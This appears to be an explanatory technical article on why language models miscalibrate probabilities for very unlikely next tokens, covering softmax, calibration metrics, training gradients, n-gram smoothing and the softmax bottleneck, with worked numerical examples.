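# Language model probabilities for very unlikely tokens: why they are miscalibrated and how to interpret them

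## What is a next-token distribution, and what would it mean for its tail to be calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text (the context), the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Chatbots write by drawing from this distribution one token at a time, and researchers also examine it directly as evidence about what the network has computed.

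Given the context "My name", GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019) assigns "is" a probability of 0.96, according to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022). The paper also counts "'s", "was" and "isn" (the start of "isn't") as reasonable continuations. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, and every one of them gets a probability. One entry is "RandomRedditor", which appears in a list of GPT-2 tokens in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026); another is "Petroleum". Suppose (the figures are invented) that "RandomRedditor" is at rank 9,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁷, and "Petroleum" is far below it at 10⁻⁹. It is far from obvious that the 10⁻⁷ means anything, and any explanation of the gap assumes that it does. For example, the model might have linked "My name" with "RandomRedditor" because people introduce themselves on forums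 and the token looks like a username.

### From hidden state to probability

At each position the network computes a vector, the hidden state **h**, which holds on the order of a thousand numbers in GPT-2. The unembedding matrix **W** has one row of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final hidden state is that token's logit, $z_i$ (some models add a fixed offset per token). The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

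$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy model small enough to check by hand. Its hidden state is a single number, 2.55, and the output matrix rows for its three tokens are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Multiplying each row by the hidden state gives logits of 1.40, 1.81 and 0.74. Their exponentials are 4.07, 6.11 and 2.09, and dividing each by their sum, about 12.27, gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

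Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. They depend only on the differences between logits, and $z_i - z_j$ is the natural logarithm of $p_i/p_j$. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that GPT-2's logits on Wikipedia text are mostly strongly negative, with a standard deviation between about 2 and 4. Only the spread matters for the probabilities, since a gap of 3 between two logits makes one token about twenty times as probable as the other.

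Softmax also never outputs exactly zero, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because that would require a logit of minus infinity, which finite rows and finite hidden states cannot produce. *Top-nσ* (2024) counts this among the sources of noise in the distribution, since irrelevant tokens should get zero probability and the architecture cannot assign it. So "RandomRedditor" had to get some positive probability after "My name", whether or not any training text was relevant.

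Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "is" follows "My name", the loss at that position is 0.04. If a token with probability 10⁻⁷ follows instead, the loss is 16.1. Nobody knows the true distribution behind a text, so, as Finlayson and colleagues note, training treats the one observed token as if its probability had been 1. A token that never appears affects the loss only by taking probability from the tokens that do, so training constrains its probability only weakly.

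### Unlikely here, or rare everywhere

The tail of a next-token distribution is the large set of tokens that have very small probability in a given context. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls it the "unreliable tail" and puts its size at tens of thousands of tokens, while a "nucleus" of one to a thousand tokens holds nearly all the probability. Where the tail begins depends on the context. After "My name", the single token "is" covers 95% of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues point out that after "The", it can take more than ten thousand of GPT-2's most likely words to reach such a share.

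A token can be in the tail without being rare in the corpus. The word "the" is very common in English but very unlikely after "My name". "Petroleum" is also an ordinary word that is unlikely there. The fragment "arijuana", also a GPT-2 token, is very unlikely after almost any text, but likely after a capital "M" in an article about cannabis. A token like "RandomRedditor" is probably both rare in the corpus and unlikely after "My name". Rare tokens cause additional problems because their rows in the unembedding matrix got little training.

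*Top-nσ* finds that the logits of the vast majority of tokens follow a Gaussian curve and takes this as a sign that the tail is noise. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* fits the same kind of data with a heavier-tailed Student t distribution. Neither fit seems able to settle whether the tail is noise, because the curve would look the same if the tokens along it were shuffled. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) deliberately ignores token identities. It sorts the logits by rank and finds that a two-parameter law, fitted to a small set of top tokens, approximately reconstructs the whole distribution. So the logit at rank 9,000 may be quite predictable, but the curve doesn't show which token has that rank or why.

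### What calibration asks for

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Similarly, a model that gives the token "RandomRedditor" a probability of 10⁻⁷ in many contexts is calibrated there if the token comes next in one out of ten million of them.

The test needs a population of contexts, and the verdict depends on which one, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, come with a natural choice: more text like their training data. Chat models have gone through further training towards preferred answers, so no corpus plays that role for them. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks a related kind of calibration, one that concerns the meaning of whole answers.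 (The word has other uses as well. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ask whether the entropy of a model's generated text matches its loss on human text, which is a property of long passages and says little about any one token.)

Calibration is an average over contexts, so a calibrated model can still give wrong probabilities in individual contexts. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the extreme case of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the unigram distribution, meaning each token's overall frequency in the corpus. This predictor is perfectly calibrated. A less extreme case can occur in the tail. If a token has a true probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in half of all contexts and zero in the other half, a model that always gives it 10⁻⁷ is wrong in every context but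 still calibrated for that token, because 10⁻⁷ is the average of the true probabilities.

Even a perfectly calibrated tail would not support the analyst's story about usernames, because calibration is measured across many contexts and the analyst cares about only one, "My name". A probability in a single context can be tested only if something determines the right value. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses templates to build texts that determine it, including one that implies a probability of 98/197 for "red" and 99/197 for "blue". But these texts offer a choice between a few named options, and it is hard to imagine a template that would fix the right probability of "RandomRedditor" at 10⁻⁷.

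### Two sizes of error

Suppose the model gives a token probability 10⁻⁷ when the true probability is 10⁻⁹. The absolute error is about 10⁻⁷, which is negligible for almost any purpose. But the model's probability is 100 times too high, an error of 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in log-probability. On the GPT-2 figures above, that is between one and a little over two standard deviations of the logits, enough to move a token past thousands of others in the ranking. The error can be ignored when drawing a single token from the model, but not when comparing logits or ranks.

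If a token's true probability is exactly zero, the log error is infinite for any positive probability the model assigns. Finlayson and colleagues note that some tokens might have a true probability of zero, such as "ate" after "I went to the", so they bound only how much a model can underestimate log-probabilities.

Small absolute errors also add up. If a vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, 100 of them plausible in some context, and the other 127,900 have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each, those others together hold about 1.3% of the probability. One draw will most likely miss them, but over a passage of 200 tokens with a tail like this at each step, the chance of drawing at least one is about 92%. At 10⁻⁹ each, it would be about 2.5%. This fits what Holtzman and colleagues found when they sampled from GPT-2's full distribution and got incoherent text, which they blamed on tail tokens being "over-represented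 in the aggregate". Such evidence concerns the tail's total probability and doesn't show whether any particular token's probability is too high or too low.

### Why the usual scores miss the tail

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It takes only the model's most likely token in each context, groups these predictions into bins by probability, and averages the gap between predicted probability and accuracy across the bins. Base models do well by this measure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found errors of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across ten Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 points across thirteen Qwen models. But for the context "My name", ECE evaluates only the 0.96 probability of "is" and ignores the other 50,000 probabilities.

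Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, wanted a score for the whole distribution. Theirs takes every token's probability at every position and sorts all of them into bins of equal width. With ten bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so a token at 10⁻⁷ shares it with a token at 0.09. Now shuffle the tail probabilities at random among the tail tokens, separately in each context. The sum of probabilities in the lowest bin stays the same, and so does the number of times the next token came from that bin. Full-ECE does not move at all, although the shuffle has destroyed whatever information the tail held. (Liu and colleagues call their criterion "full calibration". Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the same words for a stricter one, which considers all the contexts that share the same whole distribution and asks that the next tokens there follow it.)

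Classwise ECE scores each token separately, which is closer to what the analyst needs, but most tokens appear too rarely to score reliably. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared one to ten times. When they varied the number of bins, the classwise score had a relative standard deviation of over 40%, against about 8% for Full-ECE. They argue for Full-ECE because it is more stable, but that stability comes from the same pooling that hides the tail's calibration.

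In a more flexible check, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the whole distribution, using only the model's own predictions, and measured how much the loss on fresh text fell. Across 45 base-model checkpoints, it fell by less than 0.34%. They note that this reduction is a lower bound on the calibration error, since a better correction might have lowered the loss further. The loss also weights each token by how often it occurs, so the predicted probability of a token that should appear once in ten million predictions could be off by a factor of 100 with hardly any effect on the loss.

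### What it costs to check one token

If a token comes next at rate *p*, its expected count over *n* predictions is *np*, with random scatter of about the square root of *np*. Estimating *p* with a relative error of about 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences. That means a billion predictions at a rate of 10⁻⁷ and a hundred billion at 10⁻⁹, all from contexts where the model gave the token about that probability.

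Coarser questions need less data. Thirty million predictions without one occurrence are enough to reject a true rate of 10⁻⁷ at the usual 95% level, so a large corpus can be enough to detect an overestimate by a factor of 100. Pooling tokens reduces the number of predictions needed even further. With 127,900 tail tokens at each position, fewer than 8,000 predictions contain a billion token-level trials, enough to estimate the tail's average rate to within about 10%. But the analyst doesn't want an average over the tail.

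*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) measured how often small transformers ranked a given token most likely on randomly drawn inputs, for tokens where this happened at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values took 2³² runs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and each of eight input distributions. At the lowest rate, that many runs gives only about four expected occurrences, with a standard deviation of about half that. Human text is harder to measure this way because a particular long context usually has only one recorded continuation, whereas a program can keep generating random inputs.

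### What "true probability" can mean

Calling a model's probability wrong assumes that there is a true probability to compare it with. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is not entirely clear what "true probability" means for natural language. They provisionally take it to come from an idealised distribution, of which internet text is implicitly a sample. This distribution assigns a probability to every possible next token in every context, but no one can observe it.

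The observable alternative is to count how often each token followed this exact context in a corpus. These counts work well for short, common contexts. For longer ones, the estimates are zero almost everywhere, as Hewitt and colleagues say of models built from such counts, because most long contexts occur once or never. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) instead compares models with the spread of human answers for the next word. Those answers are informative about the plausible continuations, but no realistic panel would be large enough to measure a rate of 10⁻⁷.

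The choice between corpus counts and an idealised source matters most for the support, the set of tokens whose true probability is above zero. In any ordinary corpus, "RandomRedditor" very likely never follows "My name", so its true probability would be zero and the model's 10⁻⁷ would be infinitely too high in log terms. Under the idealised source, somebody may well type it. The true probability might then be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹², which would make the model's 10⁻⁷ too high by 2.3 or 11.5 nats.

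## Why does training leave probability on implausible tokens?

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model outputs the true distribution, including the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, so the loss function itself does not cause the errors. Giving "RandomRedditor" too much probability after "My name" does raise the loss, but only slightly. Because the increase is so small, the training text is finite, and the network's capacity is limited, such errors tend to survive training.

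### What an error in the tail costs

Write *q* for a token's true probability in some context and *p* for the model's. The average loss in that context is $-\sum q \ln p$, and the lowest value any model can reach is $-\sum q \ln q$. With $r = p/q$, the difference between the two is $-\sum q \ln r$. Both distributions sum to 1, so $\sum q(r-1)$ is zero, and adding it changes nothing:

$$\text{excess loss} = \sum_i q_i\,(r_i - 1 - \ln r_i)$$

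In this form no term is negative, and a term is zero only if the model's probability for that token is exactly right. We can therefore treat each term as the penalty for the error on one token. For a token with *q* = 0, the term is *p*.

| True probability *q* | Model's probability *p* | Cost (nats per prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
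| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Misjudging the probability of a token like "is" by one percentage point adds almost 80 times as much to the loss as overestimating a 10⁻⁷ token tenfold. The misordering in the analyst's puzzle from the previous section would add even less. Suppose the true probabilities are 10⁻⁹ for "RandomRedditor" and 10⁻⁷ for "Petroleum", and the model swaps them. Correcting the order would lower the loss in that context by less than half a millionth of a nat.

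These small increases in loss add up over the vocabulary. Giving 50,000 impossible tokens a probability of 10⁻⁷ each adds 0.005 nats in total, and giving them 10⁻⁵ each would add half a nat. Underestimates add up too. Hewitt and colleagues stress that the loss on an observed token goes to infinity as the model's probability for it approaches zero. But for a single token with a true probability of *q* = 10⁻⁷, even a model probability of 10⁻¹⁷ adds only 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the average loss. For 50,000 such tokens, the increase is 0.11 nats. Training therefore meaningfully constrains the total probability of the tail, but barely constrains how it is divided among the tail tokens.

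### The gradient on a logit

Training adjusts the network by following the gradient of the loss. For one prediction the loss is $-z_y + \ln \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, where *y* is the token that came next. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token *i* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other. A token that did not come next gets a downward push on its logit equal to its current probability. At *p* = 0.01 the push is 0.01, and at 10⁻⁷ it is 10⁻⁷, so the correction fades as the token becomes less likely.

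In an idealised case where each update moves the logit by exactly its gradient and nothing else changes, 1/*p* grows by about 1 per update. An impossible token then needs roughly a thousand updates to fall to 10⁻³, ten million to reach 10⁻⁷ and a hundred million to reach 10⁻⁸. In real training, optimisers rescale gradients, step sizes are much smaller, and all contexts share the same weights, so a token's logit after "My name" also falls because of what the network learned elsewhere. The numbers are therefore only a guide to why direct evidence is slow to reduce the probability by the last few factors of ten.

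When the token does come next, its logit gets an upward push of nearly 1. At *p* = 10⁻⁷, this cancels the downward pushes from ten million non-occurrences. Averaged over many predictions, the gradient is *p* − *q*, which is zero when *p* equals the true probability *q*. But few contexts occur often enough for that average to be reliable when *q* is around 10⁻⁷, so most of the information about a tail token's probability in one context has to come from other contexts.

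### Pooling similar contexts

Borrowing from other contexts works only to the extent that the network can tell them apart. Suppose that 1% of the contexts ending in "My name" come from broken forum pages where usernames run into the sentences, and that "RandomRedditor" has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of coming next in those contexts and zero in the other 99%. If the network computes nearly the same hidden state for all of these contexts, it has to give "RandomRedditor" nearly the same probability in all of them. The average loss is lowest when that probability is the average of the true probabilities, 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. *Top-nσ* lists noise in the training data as one source of the noisy tail.

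That answer is calibrated but wrong in every context, like the constant 10⁻⁷ in the previous section. It is 100 times too low on the forum pages, and everywhere else the true probability is zero, so the error in log probability is infinite. The few contexts with high values also pull up an ordinary average, so pooling overestimates the probability in most contexts and severely underestimates it in a few.

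A larger or better-trained network might learn to recognise broken forum pages. For this token, the gain would be 10⁻⁶ × ln 100, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats per prediction. Unless the same distinction helps with many other tokens, using the network's capacity elsewhere would reduce the loss more.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that minimising cross-entropy loss should make a model calibrated on average, for whole responses rather than tokens. A model can be rescaled by multiplying the probability of every response above some threshold by a common factor and renormalising. The derivative of the loss with respect to that factor, taken at 1, has the same magnitude as the model's miscalibration at the threshold. If it were large, this simple rescaling would lower the loss, and a network flexible enough to approximate the rescaling should already have learned it. According to the paper,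 this condition is weaker than expected calibration error, and post-trained models may lose the property because reinforcement learning optimises something other than cross-entropy. The same argument applies to tail tokens as a group, because if together they had 30% too much probability, shrinking them by a common factor would lower the loss. But correcting one token in one context takes a separate adjustment that barely lowers the loss.

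### Estimating what has not yet occurred

Long before neural networks, statisticians faced the same problem of estimating how much probability belongs to events that have not yet appeared in a sample. This probability is called the missing mass, and the Good–Turing estimator sets it to the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If one observation is removed at random, the chance that its item appears nowhere in the rest of the sample equals that share. The next observation is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being new should be about the same. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) bases its argument on this close match between the missing mass and the share of items seen once.

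Suppose a corpus records 1,000 continuations of some phrase, with 40 tokens occurring once and 10 occurring twice (invented figures). The estimated missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen tokens, is 40/1,000, or 4%. Making room for it requires lowering the probabilities of some observed tokens. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij et al., 2024) describes Good–Turing smoothing, which replaces a count of 1 with 2 × 10/40 = 0.5, so each token seen once gets a probability of 0.05% instead of 0.1%.

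The estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen tokens, called the missing mass. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a missing mass of 4% averages about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per unseen token, and the counts don't show which unseen tokens should get more. The missing mass is also easier to estimate in absolute terms than in relative ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* cites a bound under which a sample of 10,000 has less than a 0.02% chance of leaving a missing mass 3 percentage points or more above its expected value. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator gets the ratio of estimated to actual missing mass right for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

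A model that assigned zero probability to every event it hadn't seen in training would be badly miscalibrated on those events. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes how, for facts that occur rarely in training text, perfect calibration could force a model to put probability on completions it never saw, some of them false.

More data shrinks the missing mass, but slowly for text. Cao and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which *m* tokens are drawn independently from a power law, so the token at frequency rank *i* has probability proportional to $1/i^a$. The share of tokens seen once then falls as $m^{1/a-1}$. They measured *a* = 1.114 on a collection of stories, which gives an exponent of about −0.10, so cutting the share tenfold takes about ten billion times as much data. For code, with *a* = 1.5, it takes a thousand times as much. This result applies to single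 tokens, and a large corpus contains nearly every token in the vocabulary. Cao and colleagues extend it by analogy to rare concepts. Extending it to pairs of a context and a next token seems at least as natural, because no corpus comes close to containing all such pairs.

### What n-gram models did about it

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the last few tokens in its training text. Without smoothing, it gives zero probability to any continuation missing from that text, and one such continuation in a test text makes the loss infinite. Practitioners therefore smoothed the counts, and the methods that Malagutti and colleagues review differ mainly in where the probability of unseen tokens comes from.

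The crudest method adds a small constant to every count. With 1,000 recorded continuations, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a constant of 0.01, each unseen token gets a probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. Together, the unseen tokens get about a third of the probability, far more than the Good–Turing estimate of 4% in the example above. The method also gives "RandomRedditor" and "Petroleum" the same probability if neither has occurred.

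Jelinek–Mercer smoothing instead mixes the estimate with one from a shorter context, mixes that with one from a still shorter context, and so on down to the unigram or uniform distribution. Katz smoothing keeps large counts, discounts small ones by Good–Turing factors, and distributes the freed probability among the unseen tokens in proportion to the shorter-context estimate. Under either method, the order of the unseen tokens is meaningful, but it reflects what follows "name" in general or how common each token is in the corpus. If "Petroleum" ranks above "RandomRedditor" after "My name" in such a model, it is probably because "Petroleum" appears more often in the corpus.

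### A language model as a smoothed distribution

Neural language models have no explicit smoothing step, but they do generalise. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a model learning that "home" can appear where "house" did. Even so, a model has to leave some probability on implausible tokens unless it can learn exactly which continuations are impossible, and language is too complicated for that. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that training adds to this effect because a model often goes through its data only once, so every training step uses text it has not seen before.

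They describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution $P^*$ and a smoothing distribution $Q$:

$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\,Q$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the context and stays near 1, for instance above 0.8. $Q$ is close to uniform, giving every token a probability between $(1-\delta)/V$ and $(1+\delta)/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\delta$ is a small constant. A token outside the support gets all its probability from $Q$, so its probability is at most $(1-\lambda)(1+\delta)/V$. For $\lambda = 0.8$, $V = 50{,}000$ and $\delta$ near zero, this maximum is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

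Two principles for truncation sampling follow from this. The absolute principle is that a sampler should never discard a token whose probability is above the ceiling, because such a token must have some true probability. The relative principle is that a sampler should discard a token only if its probability is also low compared with the rest of the distribution. For this second principle, Hewitt and colleagues assume that smoothing is weaker in contexts with many plausible continuations, so implausible tokens have lower probabilities there. Their sampler uses the smaller of two cutoffs. With one of the settings they discuss, the cutoff is 0.0009 in a context like "My name" but 0.00003 in a context whose entropy equals that of an even choice among 1,000 tokens.

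In a footnote, the paper calls its assumption about high-entropy contexts probably its most tenuous one. It argues that a context like "The" has high entropy because the model has seen many examples of what can follow. But a model can also produce a spread-out distribution because it has little idea what comes next, and in that case we would expect more smoothing, not less.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, to show what happens to a text when a model samples from the smoothing distribution. Without smoothing, the model wrote locally coherent text about a flight controller for a quadcopter. With uniform smoothing, it began a sentence about a medical disorder and then broke down into a string of unrelated words. One bad token leads to more because, once the model draws a token that never followed the current context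 in its training data, the next context contains a sequence it has never seen, and it can only draw from the smoothing distribution. This doesn't show that neural models smooth uniformly, since Hewitt and colleagues added the uniform distribution by hand.

### Is the smoothing part really near uniform?

Judging by the shape of the tail, $Q$ is probably not near-uniform. *Top-nσ* argues that the uniform assumption is mistaken and replaces it with a log-normal distribution, which softmax produces from Gaussian logits. If those logits have a standard deviation of 1.9, which the paper treats as typical, the middle 95% of tail tokens differ in probability by up to a factor of about 1,700. A near-uniform $Q$ with δ = 0.5 allows only a factor of 3.

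The logits also fall with rank much more steeply than they would under a uniform distribution. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* fits the top 2,000 logits and finds that they fall by 1.4 to 1.7 per unit of ln(rank) in trained models, compared with about 0.2 at initialisation. At a slope of 1.5, the token at rank 200 is about 30 times as probable as the one at rank 2,000. But many of those 2,000 tokens may be real continuations, in which case the slope describes $P^*$ and not $Q$.

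Measurements deeper in the tail are stronger evidence against a uniform $Q$. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) fitted more than 100,000 distributions on Wikipedia text and found that probabilities from rank 6 to rank 100,000 mostly follow a power law with an exponent around 1.8. At that rate, they fall by a factor of about 4,000 between ranks 1,000 and 100,000. The lowest probabilities were usually around 10⁻¹⁰. This limits the size of any uniform component, which would give every token a probability of at least $(1-\lambda)(1-\delta)/V$. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and δ = 0.5, the component could hold no more than about 0.003% of the total probability. Nearly all the probability in the tail would then have to come from $P^*$, and tens of thousands of tokens that no reader would accept would count as true continuations. It seems more reasonable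 to conclude that $Q$ varies a lot from token to token.

The probability left on implausible tokens may roughly follow the unigram distribution (how often each token occurs in the corpus), as in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the higher the entropy of a model's output, the closer it tends to be to these token frequencies. The paper also identified individual neurons that directly move the output towards or away from the token frequencies, so at least part of the effect comes from a mechanism inside the network. The rest could arise because the true distribution is closer to the unigram distribution in open-ended contexts. If the leftover probability does follow token frequencies, an implausible token could rank fairly high just because it is common.

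The cutoff principles can still hold without a uniform $Q$, because they need only a ceiling on the probability of impossible tokens. If $Q$ follows token frequencies, however, the ceiling is higher for common tokens than for rare ones, so any single cutoff will keep some common tokens that make no sense and remove some rare ones that do. Finlayson and colleagues derive a ceiling with no assumption about $Q$. If the model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than *d*, it gives every token at least $e^{-d}$ times its true probability, so at most $1-e^{-d}$ of the total probability can be misplaced. But to guarantee a cutoff of 0.0009 this way, the model could not put any token more than about 0.09% below its true probability, and errors from the limited rank of the output layer alone may well exceed that.

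### Training choices that change the tail

In one case the mixture model is literally true. Label smoothing changes the training target: the token that came next gets 1 − ε instead of 1, and the remaining ε is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. The loss is then lowest at

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}$$

so $Q$ is exactly uniform and the best probability for an impossible token is ε/*V*. With ε = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, that is 2 × 10⁻⁶. A hundredfold difference between true probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ shrinks to less than 5%, and ordinary fitting errors can easily reverse the order. Malagutti and colleagues, who prove that for n-gram models label smoothing amounts to adding a constant to every count, report that it is particularly common in machine translation. They also show how to turn other n-gram smoothing methods into training targets for neural networks,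 and on two small datasets some of these did better than label smoothing. An analyst who wants to read anything into a tail should first find out whether the developers used such a target.

Efficient training code can also change the tail. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that computes the loss with far less memory. The program divides the work into blocks of tokens and skips the gradient for any block in which every probability is below 2⁻¹² (about 0.00024). On average, a model's probabilities fall below this level by about the 50th most likely token, so the program skips most of the vocabulary, which makes the computation about 3.5 times faster.

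Each skipped gradient is tiny, but training relies on their sum to lower the probabilities in the tail. About 4,000 tokens just below the threshold could hold nearly all the probability, and none would be corrected. When Wijmans and colleagues first used the method for pretraining, performance on held-out text suffered. They traced this partly to rounding errors in the program's sums and partly to the filter, which left no gradient on the output matrix rows for tokens with little or no support in the training data. With these gradients computed in full and more precise sums, the method matched ordinary training on four models.

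Fine-tuning starts from a model whose tail probabilities pretraining has already pushed down. In this setting, the fast version gave almost the same loss curves as the standard method, which is good evidence that it doesn't harm the model's predictions for likely tokens. The probabilities of individual tail tokens could still have drifted by large factors, because each such error adds less than a millionth of a nat to the loss.

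## How does a small output layer tie unrelated tokens together?

A language model could not correct every tail probability separately, even if the loss rewarded it. A model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096 computes all its logits from 4,096 numbers. If the hidden state changes in a way that raises the logit of "is", most other logits change too, by amounts that depend on the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

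### The rank limit

The original argument comes from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). A model's logits form a table with one row per context and one column per token. Each entry is the dot product of a hidden state and a token's row in **W**, so the table is the product of two matrices that share an inner dimension *d*, the hidden size. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. This table's rank is at most *d*, however many contexts there are. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator from every entry in that row. This raises the rank by at most one, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most *d* + 1.

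If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank than that, the model must be wrong in at least one context. The argument assumes that every true probability is positive, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) notes that the limit holds whatever functions compute the hidden states, so adding layers does not help. Finlayson and colleagues measured the rank for GPT-2 XL on web text and found that it levelled off at 1,600, the model's hidden size, as they added contexts.

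*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* hypothesizes that natural language has high rank. In the strict sense this is hard to doubt, since small irregularities in the tail of each context would be enough to raise the rank. It is harder to say how large the errors must be. A classical theorem gives the smallest total squared error that a table of limited rank can achieve, but it counts an error of one nat on "Petroleum" as heavily as one on "is", while the training loss gives far more weight to likely tokens. A well-trained network therefore uses its *d* numbers mainly to predict likely tokens accurately, and the tail logits follow from that.

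### Four tokens in a parallelogram

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) mentions a simple case. The vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" tend to form a parallelogram, so that the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen". If this holds exactly for their rows in **W**, then in every context

$$z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}, \qquad p_{\text{king}}\,p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}}\,p_{\text{man}}$$

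Suppose the only tokens are "king", "woman", "queen" and "man", and in some context the next word is "king" or "woman", with a true probability of 0.5 each. The model can't output this distribution or anything close to it. If it gave "king" and "woman" 0.4 each, the probabilities of "queen" and "man" would also have to multiply to 0.16. But those two would have only 0.2 to share, so their product could be at most 0.01. The model gets the lowest possible loss by giving all four tokens 0.25, which means that two impossible words get half the probability. Chang and McCallum (2022) generalised this observation to other groups of words and showed that a single hidden state cannot produce some distributions with several separate peaks.

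This mistake adds 0.69 nats to the loss whenever the context occurs, so if the context were common, training would distort the parallelogram. Similar constraints hold even for unrelated tokens. With a hidden size of 4,096, any 4,098 tokens satisfy at least one fixed linear relation among their log-probabilities. Once the model has set the probabilities of 4,097 tokens relative to one another, those generally determine the relative probabilities of the other 124,159.

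### What a loss minimum leaves open

Write **p** for the model's distribution in one context and **q** for the true one. As before, the average gradient of the loss on the logits is **p** − **q**. The hidden state affects the loss only through the logits **Wh**, so by the chain rule its gradient is $\mathbf{W}^\top(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q})$. At a minimum this is zero:

$$\mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{q}$$

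The left side is the average of the rows of **W**, weighted by the model's probability for each token. The right side is the same average under the true probabilities. Training the hidden state makes the two averages match, which gives *d* equations for a distribution over *V* tokens. The errors must also sum to zero, since both distributions sum to 1. That leaves *V* − *d* − 1 independent directions of error (124,159 in the example) that produce no gradient for the hidden state.

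In the parallelogram, an even split between "king" and "woman" has its average row at the centre, as does an even split between "queen" and "man", so the model has to give the same output for both. Among all distributions with the same average row, the softmax output is the one with the highest entropy. The model therefore spreads probability as widely as those *d* equations allow, including over tokens that the context rules out.

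Training also adjusts the rows of **W**, which adds further conditions. For each token, the errors *p* − *q*, multiplied by the hidden state and weighted by how often each context occurs, must sum to zero over all contexts. This gives 4,096 equations per token, far fewer than the billions of contexts in a training corpus. A token's probability can therefore be too high in some contexts and too low in others, as long as these errors are uncorrelated with the hidden state. This analysis assumes that the network finds the best hidden state for every context, which real networks only approximate.

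### Using the matrix to find impossible tokens

Finlayson and colleagues turned the equation into a test. If no distribution with $q_i = 0$ satisfies it, then token *i* must have a positive true probability. In their three-token model from earlier, tokens A, B and C have rows of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29 and probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, so the probability-weighted average of the rows is 0.585. Without B, the average could be at most 0.55, so B must have a positive true probability. The equation alone doesn't prove the same for A or C. Probabilities of 0.70 for B and 0.30 for C give the right average without A, and probabilities of 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B give it without C.

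They then also assume that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. A's true probability can then be at most 0.63, which rules out the solution without C, so C must be possible too. The solution without A is still allowed, so A, the second most likely token, may have a true probability of zero even though C, the least likely, cannot. No probability cutoff could give this result, because any cutoff that keeps C also keeps A.

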